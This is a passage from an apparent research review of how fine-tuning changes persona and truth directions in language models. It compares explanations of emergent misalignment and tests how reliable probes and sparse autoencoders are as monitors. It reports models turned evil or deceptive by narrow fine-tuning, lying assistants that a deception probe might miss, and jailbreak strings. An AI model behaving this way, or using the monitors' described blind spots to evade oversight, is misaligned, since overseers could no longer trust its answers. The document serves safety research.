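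The truth scores in the table are only roughly comparable. The misaligned model's score is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the others are for outdated beliefs. The score for Open Character Training also comes from a different layer, and at the layer used for the misaligned model it is 0.20. The misaligned model also defended false statements about ordinary facts at high rates, so its firmness is not specific to evil claims. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

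The role-playing models evidently represent what a persona would accept separately from what is true. A second probe distinguished the two kinds of false statement with 95% accuracy, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine similarity −0.003).

Longer conversations may have a larger effect. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information represented as factual at the start can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The effect of steering along a direction can change just as much. The shifts mainly affect information about the conversation's topic, while representations of general knowledge mostly stay the same. A truth probe that correctly classifies statements about capital cities might therefore still fail on the claims under discussion.

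### Crossing two models with two probes

These conclusions depend on the truth probe still working after fine-tuning. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues used 30 personas, adding fictional characters such as Gandalf and living people such as Greta Thunberg. For each persona, they trained a new probe on the role-play fine-tuned model, using the same true and false statements as before. They then scored 14,400 statements with each probe on each model. The table gives the average scores before rescaling.

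| | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.891 | −1.317 |
| Fine-tuned model | −1.242 | −1.606 |

Each column shows how scores changed after fine-tuning when the probe stays the same. Scores fell by 0.351 with the original probe and by 0.289 with the retrained one. If fine-tuning had rotated the truth direction, the two probes should give different falls, but the falls differ by only 0.062, roughly a fifth of their size. The probes' weight vectors also had a cosine similarity of about 0.97.

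Each row compares the two probes on the same activations. The retrained probe scores about 0.4 lower than the old probe in both models, so it has a lower baseline. A developer who compared the original model's score under the old probe with the fine-tuned model's score under the retrained probe would see a fall of 0.715, more than half of which comes from switching probes. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore rescale each probe's scores before comparing them.

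The four averages can't show whether the model adopted the persona's beliefs, because they combine true and false statements of every kind. Fine-tuning made statements in general look slightly less true. Evidence about belief has to come from comparing claims the persona would accept with claims it would reject.

The choice of layer is also a weakness. The researchers trained the probes on plain text but mostly applied them to statements in chat format. In Llama, the plain-text probe fell to chance on chat-format statements at layers 24 to 30, and the two-by-two comparison used layer 30. If that comparison also used chat-format statements, the two probes could agree without either measuring truth. At layer 56, which the researchers used for most of their main results, the original probe still ranked true chat-format statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92. The cosine similarity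 between the original and retrained role-play probes at that layer was 0.82, so the direction is less stable than the 0.97 suggests.

### When the truth direction does turn

The other kinds of fine-tuning moved the truth direction much further. After fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, the cosine similarity between the old and new truth probes was 0.58 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.49 in Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 in Qwen 2.5 14B. After Open Character Training in Llama, it was 0.40.

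Sturgeon and colleagues therefore measured the misaligned models with both probes. For statements denying historical atrocities, Qwen 3 8B's truth score rose by 0.16 with the retrained probe and by 0.52 with the original. Llama's rose by 0.29 and 0.48, respectively. Both probes show a rise, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the representation moved, but the size of the measured shift depends heavily on the probe.

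With Open Character Training, the two probes disagreed in the opposite direction. In Llama, the retrained probe showed the persona's false beliefs rising by 0.20 relative to the matched false statements, while the original probe showed a rise of only 0.04. The researchers then kept the original probe's direction but used the fine-tuned model's own true and false statements to reset the 0 and 1 points of its scale. This gave a rise of 0.39, so the old scale had hidden a signal that the original direction still captured.

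The retrained probe might still have been responding to a historical era's subject matter rather than to truth. To test this, the researchers removed the direction that separates what a persona would accept from what it would reject. After the removal, 61% of the rise remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen 3 8B, so topic is unlikely to explain all of the rise.

### Deception probes in persona coordinates

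A developer could try to build a probe that depends less on the setting, instead of retraining one for every new setting. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, reasoned that a probe trained on thousands of numbers can learn quirks of its dataset, so they limited theirs to a few directions along which honest and deceptive personas differ.

Mahadik and Skapars had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. Each persona answered ten questions about whether to disclose awkward information. The researchers averaged the activations into one vector per persona and found the principal components of these vectors, as Lu and colleagues did for their 275 roles. The first component cleanly separated the honest personas from the deceptive ones.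 Mahadik and Skapars also built a similar set of directions for sycophancy from personas such as flatterers and critics.

They trained a probe on each of five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, then tested it on the others. Each probe was a logistic regression fitted to the activations' positions on the top three components. For most pairs of different datasets, these probes had a higher AUROC than probes trained on the full activations, with the largest gains where the full-activation probes had transferred badly. Some scores fell, particularly when the training and test examples came from the same dataset, where dataset-specific clues help. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one set of directions also improved many transfers between the two behaviours.

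Reducing activations to any small set of numbers might help by making it harder for the probe to memorise quirks. Mahadik and Skapars therefore included two further baselines, a random direction and the principal components of the training dataset. A random direction is easy to beat, since it will usually have little to do with deception. The principal components are a fairer comparison, because they keep the main variation in the examples without using personas. Mahadik and Skapars conclude that persona coordinates generalise better than full activations, which is a weaker claim than that the personas cause the improvement.

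The evidence is preliminary in other ways too. The test sets contain between 22 and 201 examples, so individual scores are noisy. The researchers tried several families of deceptive personas, and adding more did not steadily improve the results. Most importantly, they varied the dataset but not the persona, so none of their tests applies a probe from a default assistant to a copy that fine-tuning has made deceptive, which is the case developers worry about.

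### What to retest after a fine-tune

After fine-tuning, a developer should run the old probes on examples with known labels, in the chat format and under the personas that the finished model will use. It helps to check the ranking of the scores separately from the threshold. If positive examples still score above negative ones but all the scores have shifted, resetting the threshold may be enough, as seems to have been largely the case for Open Character Training in Llama. If positive examples no longer reliably score above negative ones, the probe needs retraining.

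Retraining a probe on a fine-tuned model requires labels that are correct for that model. A truth probe can reuse its old examples, because the statement that Paris is the capital of France is true under any persona. A preference probe needs new labels, because a model with a sadistic persona may make different choices, which have to be measured. Labels for a deception probe are even harder to get, because the developer needs examples of the fine-tuned model deceiving someone. If these were easy to collect, the developer would already know that the model deceives people.

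Probes generalize better to a new persona when they are trained on several personas, even with the same amount of training data. When Gilg and colleagues kept the training set at 2,000 tasks but drew them from four prompted personas instead of one, the average correlation on a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 to 0.71. They didn't test whether this also helps with personas created by fine-tuning.

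A probe's high score on held-out examples from the persona it was trained on is little indication of how it will do on another persona. Among the probes for seven personas in Gemma, the slacker's was the most accurate on its own persona and the worst at predicting the others. The contrarian's was the least accurate on its own persona and transferred best to the others.

Good results for one trait don't guarantee good results for another. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* applied existing persona vectors to answers from models giving advice. The impoliteness vector identified contemptuous answers with an AUROC of 0.98, but the sycophancy vector scored only 0.57, barely better than guessing, at separating answers in which pushback was central from those that had none.

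## Competing explanations of what fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning on bad examples moves a model along directions that affect how harmful its answers are. Researchers disagree about why this narrow training has such broad effects, and several explanations don't involve a persona.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Under the persona selection model, training on an answer should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt. Betley and colleagues had already suggested that an unrequested flaw in code implies malice, though it could also imply sarcasm. The same reasoning applies to harmless oddities such as archaic bird names. A model trained to use them also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

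In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating over possible speakers. As an illustration, suppose that the model starts out 99% sure that the Assistant is competent and gives a 1% chance that it is malicious. A competent assistant adds an unrequested flaw 2% of the time and a malicious one 40% of the time. After one flawed answer, the probability of malice is

(0.01 × 0.4) / (0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 17%

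and after a second it is about 80%. If the user asks for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the answer is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. This would explain why insecure code does little broad harm when the training prompts request it.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues is harder to explain with the persona selection model. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". That prompt should have accounted for the flaws in the code, but GPT-4.1 still gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that called it a direct, honest assistant. The harmless prompts share the training prompt's opening words, so GPT-4.1 may have linked that format to the evil character, though the persona selection model did not predict this.

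Most of the interpretability evidence that Marks and colleagues cite concerns the reuse of base-model representations after post-training. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the post-trained model. Latents that respond to sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm in human writing produce the same behaviour in the Assistant when researchers inject them. Marks and colleagues also cite the toxic persona latent, the presence of the Assistant Axis in base models, and Chen and colleagues' finding that prompting and fine-tuning both cause shifts along the same persona vectors.

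Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates. If so, researchers would find mostly reused features even if there were many new ones. Some new features do exist, including ones for refusal and for questions about the model's emotions, though in one study they made up less than 1% of the total. Partly because such features exist, Marks and colleagues consider the strict Bayesian version too strong.

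### Is there agency beyond the persona?

Even if the Assistant is a character, the network that produces it might have goals of its own. Marks and colleagues leave this open and describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes (the "masked shoggoth"). At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. In between, post-training might build a simple router that switches between characters based on what earned reward.

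They illustrate the router with a model trained to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. Both would deceive the user, but in the second case no character is lying, so a probe for a deceptive persona might find nothing.

The evidence so far counts against both extremes. Claude Opus 4.6 continued a request for a cat poem, given without any chat formatting, as a fragment of a data file, much as a base model would. The output showed no sign of an agent pursuing its own ends. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 does not predict text neutrally. Marks and colleagues had it complete a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water supply. It gave a probability of 88% to the side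 of the coin that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other side. Over many such pairs, its base model usually gave each side about 50%. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything it writes.

### Persona-model collapse

In May 2026, Costa and Vicente proposed that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters. In their account, the model's concepts of "assistant", "helpful" and various kinds of misbehaviour become less distinct from one another, and every persona degrades.

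In one experiment, models played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rated 30 items from a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times each. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its ratings also became less repeatable, differing by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and item after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before fine-tuning. GPT-4o still performed perfectly on a task that required looking up a number and returning it in the same format, so it had not simply stopped following instructions.

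Much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. Across four model families, a measure of repeatability fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The spread between the characters' average ratings grew by 70%, which Costa and Vicente attribute to cruder, all-or-nothing expression. A general tendency toward extreme statements, like the one that the "provocative" latent in GPT-4o seems to produce, could also widen the spread.

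Two further results are harder to explain as a switch to a villain. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, their ratings for care and fairness fell. Most of the models trained on insecure code, answering without a role, kept both ratings high. The other result comes from Qwen3-235B's activations under 1,000 persona prompts. Costa and Vicente calculated how many directions the differences between personas effectively occupy, using the participation ratio:

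PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal component. Four equal variances of 2 give 64/16 = 4 directions, while variances of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 64/28, or about 2.3. Shifting every persona equally towards evil would not change the ratio. At the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower after fine-tuning on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the two conditions differed by only half a percentage point, and each had one training run.

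Costa and Vicente suggest an experiment to separate collapse from selection. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while penalising any change in how it answers the questionnaire in character. If the Assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed intact, selection could occur without collapse.

### Features that lie close together

A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions in activation space cannot all be at right angles. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the spread of misalignment by how these directions are arranged. According to Nadaf, who summarises and criticises their paper, they argue that strengthening one feature also strengthens its neighbours, and that features become neighbours because they occur together in pre-training text.

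A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let "insecure code" be the direction (1, 0), "cruelty" (0.6, 0.8) and "cookery" (0, 1). If training adds 5 × (1, 0) to the activations, the projection onto insecure code rises by 5, the projection onto cruelty rises by 3, and the projection onto cookery does not change. The model therefore becomes crueller without representing a cruel person. Nadaf objects that the derivation is an intuition, because Minegishi and colleagues did not measure gradients, and that it assumes the original and fine-tuned models share one set of features.

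On this account, training on one of two neighbouring features should strengthen the other, even if no plausible person combines them. Persona selection predicts more spread between traits that belong to a recognisable type of person, even if their directions are far apart. The two accounts would be easiest to distinguish in cases where these predictions differ, but such cases may be rare, because traits that belong to one type of person also tend to occur together in text.

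Li and colleagues provide related evidence from 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in an evil way. They measured each prompt's distance from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, closer prompts drew more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because they averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the result from the best layer. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended.

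Li and colleagues argue that a general evil persona would not show this pattern. They report that four original models given an evil system prompt had an average correlation of only −0.08. But the four values ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so strong trends in opposite directions largely cancelled out in the average. In OLMo, the evil prompt gave almost the same correlation as fine-tuning. The comparison also depends on the assumption that a learned persona would answer every question, but fine-tuning might teach a model to adopt it mainly in situations that resemble the training data.

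Another result from the same study is hard to explain by either distance or persona. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how evil the answers were, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100 between versions of the same question. Distance did not predict these changes, and random tokens give little evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues attribute the similar effect of nonsense strings used as jailbreaks to bugs in how the network renders the Assistant. That may be right, but the persona account is difficult to refute if any surprising result can be called a bug.

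### Easier solutions and shared machinery for harm

The training process may be part of the explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave in the training subject alone if an added penalty discourages it from changing elsewhere. But the general solution, in which the model misbehaves across subjects, fits the training data better and is more robust to perturbation, so ordinary training tends to produce it. This could be true whether or not the general solution is a character.

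*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) traces emergent misalignment to weights shared by many kinds of harmful output. Pruning those weights reduced emergent misalignment. In one example, a user was fed up with her husband. The unpruned model suggested stealing from him, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy. If the model uses these weights whichever character it plays, pruning should also make a requested villain less harmful without changing the villain's voice or biography.

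Broad effects can arise even in models trained on artificial tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each task had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" variant. The effects of narrow training on the misaligned variant of a hard task spread further when the model had seen more of that variant in pre-training. The spread rose from about 0.20 to 0.37, relative to the effect on the trained task. This supports the idea that fine-tuning draws on what the model learned in pre-training, though that need not be anything like a person.

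### Perceived hostile intent

Wyse and colleagues (2025) attribute emergent misalignment to stronger instruction-following combined with a tendency to see hostile intent. On this account, the model gives a harmful answer because it interprets the prompt as calling for one. According to Nadaf, their main evidence is that models trained on insecure code became sensitive to the wording of prompts, while the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

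The perceived-hostility explanation predicts that a clear statement of good intentions will make the answers safe, whereas a malicious character might harm a well-meaning user anyway. Dubiński and colleagues obtained misaligned answers from an assistant told to be honest, which counts against this explanation, at least for models trained with an evil system prompt. Bad medical advice is also an odd response to perceived hostility, since it would usually hurt the user.

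### Persona vectors as gateways

In the philosophy paper *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entities in a language model, if any, could count as minds. They propose that persona vectors are gateway features, single directions that control access to a large repertoire of computations already stored in the weights. In one of their examples, a model was fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes a folder's files. When asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model chose Hitler. The training could hardly have taught the model about dinner guests, so it must have given the model access to something already in its weights.

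Fine-tuning could simply train the weights to add a constant vector αv to the residual stream, where v is the persona direction. This would be the same operation as steering. It can't be the only route to misalignment, though, because Nadaf's model became misaligned even when its new weights could not write along the persona subspace.

The gateway proposal also implies that steering should work in the middle layers and fail in the late ones, because a gate has to open before the model commits to a line of computation. Beckmann and Butlin cite two studies that found this pattern. This is only weak support, because a vector added late has few layers left to influence, whatever it represents. A better test would check whether a persona direction stops working at an earlier layer than directions for, say, topic or language.

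### How the accounts fare against the results

The gateway proposal describes how a direction could have broad effects, and it is compatible with most explanations of why training moves the model along that direction. The table compares the other four main accounts.

| Result | Persona selection | Persona-model collapse | Neighbouring features | Hostile intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code does little broad harm if users ask for it | Predicted | Not explained | Only if the request changes which features are active | Fits |
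| Steering with villain and sarcasm latents controls misalignment | Predicted | Unclear | Fits if they lie near the training data | Only if they represent the user |
| Prompts closer to the training data draw more evil answers | Only if the persona depends on context | Not explained | Fits | Not explained |
| Answers in requested roles become extreme and unstable | Not predicted | Predicted | Not explained | Not explained |
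| A model trained with an evil system prompt misbehaves when told to be honest | Strained | Unclear | Unclear | Strained |

Nadaf tested more directly whether training data acts as evidence about its author. The test presented the same insecure code once with ordinary requests and once as teaching material, and measured how the first training step changed the model's preference for misaligned answers. The ordinary requests had the larger effect on 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared, and ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more strongly than insecure code did. The author's apparent intentions therefore matter, but most of the initial change has some other cause.

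If a model treats bad training data as evidence about the data's author, bad advice in four subjects should be stronger evidence of a bad author than the same amount in one. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects raised the probability of misaligned answers more than adding together four separately trained updates did. The result reversed when the measure also included the probability of aligned answers. In text judged for misalignment, the misalignment rate was 26.9% after training on four subjects and averaged 15.4% after training on one, but the difference was not statistically reliable.

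Several accounts can be true at once. Costa and Vicente present collapse as an addition to persona selection, and a preference for easily learned solutions could favour either a character or a cluster of neighbouring features. The strict Bayesian version of persona selection is harder to combine with collapse, because new evidence about the Assistant should not make a Himalayan tour guide's opinions unstable. Persona selection is still the simplest explanation of why identical code has different effects under different requests, but similarity to the training data is currently a better guide to which questions will bring out the misbehaviour.

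### When a direction deserves to be called a persona

A direction that makes answers more or less harmful might represent a character, a tone or harmfulness itself. Zhang and colleagues suspect that persona explanations describe correlations more than mechanisms, and that a "toxic" shift may just be a higher probability of bad text the model learned in pre-training. Beckmann and Butlin usefully define a persona as a stable profile that recurs across contexts and makes sense as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. A role the model plays briefly on request can be much shallower.

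To meet that standard, a direction should represent traits that are linked only because the same person has them. Steering a model towards a particular villain should also change harmless details, such as taste, biography and sense of humour, to match that villain rather than another equally cruel one. The direction should also respond to politely worded cruelty but not to coarse, kindly text. No one has run either test in this form on the toxic persona latent.

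Researchers also need to establish whose character the direction represents. Beckmann and Butlin replayed a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B drifts into calling itself conscious, and kept the model near the Assistant persona while it was writing. This hardly changed the Assistant Axis readings on the user's messages. They infer that the axis represents the user during the user's turn, so a villain reading taken there might reflect a villainous user.

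A persona should also last from one turn to the next. In a second small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored activations of the model's earlier answers in such a conversation, moving them towards the Assistant without changing the text. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten, and the edited model called itself a language model every time. The model's description of itself evidently depends on persona information stored from earlier turns, as one would expect of a character but not of a passing tone. Nobody has reported the same test on a model made malicious by fine-tuning.

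How a model describes itself is another possible sign of a character. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that misaligned models have some awareness of how they behave, and that this awareness changes when further training realigns them. A direction that changed both a model's behavior and its description of that behavior would look more like a character than one that changed only its behavior.

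Finally, a model should use the same representation to depict a character and to behave like one. Nadaf blocked fine-tuning from changing a small set of weight directions that misaligned models have in common. The model's preference for text that convincingly portrays a bad author fell from 9.3 to 3.5 on a log-probability scale, while blocking random directions left it at 9.6. Broad misalignment also fell, but only slightly more than when random directions were blocked, so the link between portraying a bad character and behaving like one remains tentative.

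## Tests of whether the tools measure what they claim to

To claim that a direction represents a persona, a researcher trains a dictionary or a probe, picks a direction, names it, steers the model with it, and has a judge model grade the answers. An error at any of these steps can go unnoticed at the later ones. Most tests of the individual steps use concrete concepts, such as baseball or living rooms, because it is easier to tell whether a tool has found baseball than whether it has found malice.

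### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on sets of 500 concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2. It took the concepts from published labels of SAE latents and used GPT-4o-mini to write texts containing each one. Each supervised method learned from 144 examples per concept.

In the detection test, each method scored new texts for the presence of the concept. Some of these used a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that only match words. In the steering test, the model answered general instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. Wu and colleagues combined the three ratings with a harmonic mean:

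score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and a single zero makes the whole score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
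| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Difference of means, the method researchers also use to build persona vectors, beat the SAE latents at both detecting concepts and steering the model. But it steered far less well than a prompt asking the model to include the concept. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914.

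A method could detect concepts well and still steer poorly. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to pick a better latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Similarly, the preference probe was accurate in Qwen-3.5-122B but barely steered the model.

AxBench probably understates what SAEs can do. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts, so some latents may have failed because their labels were wrong.

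### SAE latents as probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried to find conditions that favour SAEs. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page, and trained probes on the most relevant SAE latents for each. They expected these probes to do well when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test texts differed from the training texts. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less able to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

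If a researcher tries many SAEs and reports only the best test score, SAEs will look better than they are, because some score well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using separate validation data to choose the best probe for each task, first from five ordinary kinds and then from a set that also included SAE probes. With plentiful, balanced data, SAE probes won on validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them didn't help when data were scarce or unbalanced either. In direct comparisons with mislabelled data and with altered test texts, logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes.

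They also showed how a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes were still reading only one token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the figure dropped to 8.7%.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, a task closer to safety monitoring. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks, and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe had a nearly perfect AUROC, above 0.999, even on the new data. Single SAE latents generally did not do as well, and probes on about 20 latents fitted the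 training data but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's score. Kantamneni and colleagues found a comparable flaw in a dataset of human and AI writing, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, but an ordinary probe also revealed it.

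Sam Marks, the first author of *The Persona Selection Model*, objected to the conclusion drawn from such experiments. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that generalise better, because a dataset's definition of "harmful intent" need not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The objection is a good one, and Smith and colleagues list the same possibility. It limits what the result implies about whether latents are real features, but the linear probe is still the better choice for a developer who needs a monitor.

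Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, makes the same distinction as Peng and colleagues. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says SAEs are "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations but do worse than simpler methods once the concept is known. OpenAI used SAEs for the first purpose when it searched GPT-4o. Once researchers have identified the toxic persona, they have little reason to keep using the latent as a detector without also trying a probe.

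### The comparison in 2026

Better labels have narrowed the gap in steering. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a latent received the tag "baseball" if it was active through much of the text in posts with that tag and rarely elsewhere. On several of the sites, steering with these latents scored about as well on AxBench as the LoRA fine-tuning in the original study, though prompting still did better.

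The LoRA comparison is uneven because the LoRA scores come from AxBench's own concepts, while the new SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also scored higher with the tags, so part of the SAE gain probably comes from the tags being simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches between latents and tags from each site. They show that some latents steer well, which is useful to anyone who can choose among thousands, but they don't show that a dictionary will contain a good latent for a given persona.

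Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each latent and say that Wu and colleagues used a single strength for all of them in AxBench. But the AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength for each concept, so the improvement more likely came from the labels than from the strengths.

A harder problem for SAEs is that partly random versions did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). In these versions, either the latents' directions or their patterns of activity were constrained to random values.

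| Test | Partly random dictionary | Trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of the latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the output by editing latents | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A clear label and an effect on the output are weak evidence that a latent is a feature the model uses. The persona latents in open-weight models have passed a stricter test, in which random latents from the same dictionary rarely caused misalignment. But that test compares trained latents only with each other. Repeating the whole search on a partly random dictionary would show how often a search of this size finds a convincing villain persona by chance.

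### Missing and mixed latents

An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and no latent represents what the reconstruction leaves out. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on Qwen2.5-7B, and its error was 16% of the activations' squared length. The missing part can matter even when it is small. Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe for harmful intent had an AUROC 0.048 lower on the new prompts when trained on SAE reconstructions than when trained on the activations themselves. The difference was below 0.001 on the training data, so a test on familiar prompts would have missed it.

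An SAE can reconstruct its input well without learning the right latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, on artificial data with known features, three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

A latent may not match its label if the autoencoder allows too few latents to be active at once, a number known as L0. Lowering L0 gives a simpler description and a less exact copy, but *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that setting it too low also changes what the latents represent. Suppose that villainy has the direction (1, 0) and sarcasm (0, 1), that 80% of villainous texts are also sarcastic, and that only one latent may be active. A latent for pure villainy copies a plain villain perfectly but copies a sarcastic villain, (1, 1), as (1, 0), a squared error of 1, so its average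 error is 0.8. A latent pointing halfway between the two directions copies the sarcastic villain perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on the plain one, for an average of 0.1. Training will therefore favour the mixed latent. A researcher might then label it "villain", and steering with it would add sarcasm as well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on simulated data with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE mixed features in every latent but had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the true features. Researchers who choose between SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity would therefore reject the correct one. When two features rarely occur together, the latent for one also includes some of the other with a negative sign, so a villain latent could contain a little of "not helpful".

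For Gemma-2-2B, their measurements and probing tests both pointed to an L0 of around 200, but many public SAEs use less than 100. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o allowed 64 active latents. Nobody knows the right value for that model, but a low setting may be one reason so many of its misalignment latents involved sarcasm. Jørgensen and Hansen's results partly ease this concern, because they steered successfully with latents from dictionaries where only about ten were active. A direction that mixes concepts can still work for steering if its largest component is the right one, but it is less useful for determining whether malice or sarcasm caused the effect.

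Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) states this in its title, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that good functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A persona latent that appears in only one of two dictionaries trained on the same data may still give a useful direction, but it is a poor candidate for a basic unit of the model.

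In 2025, Heap and colleagues reported interpretable SAE latents in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. A random network still gives the same token the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find latents for particular words and for texts that share vocabulary. A latent that responds to violent words might therefore reflect the input more than anything the model has learned. Steering results like those for the toxic persona are harder to explain this way, because a random network can't produce a coherent character.

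### When the label describes the wrong thing

The texts that activate a latent are evidence about its encoder weights, but steering adds its decoder direction. A label based on those texts may therefore not describe the effect of steering. Jørgensen and Hansen compare the encoder to a detector and note that a good detector need not point along the signal it detects. Its weights may also cancel out distractions.

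Even when the encoder and decoder agree, reading and steering happen under different conditions. A latent may activate briefly on a quotation from a villain in a web page. Steering adds the latent's direction at every token of an assistant's answer, often at a strength that ordinary text never reaches, and the effect depends on how the later layers respond. Steering with a latent for descriptions of cruelty could make a model cruel, make it condemn cruelty or make it write like a newspaper.

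Labels can also be wrong about which texts activate a latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors" identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Another latent, fittingly labelled "mentions of living rooms", had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on a French version of the task, because it did not activate on the French phrase. A persona latent could similarly respond to how villains talk in English-language fiction but miss a villain who writes polite business letters.

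Average interpretability scores hide some of these problems. Smith and colleagues point out that a dictionary could get an excellent average score by devoting most of its latents to particular pairs of words, which are easy to label, even if a few constantly active, unintelligible latents did nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active.

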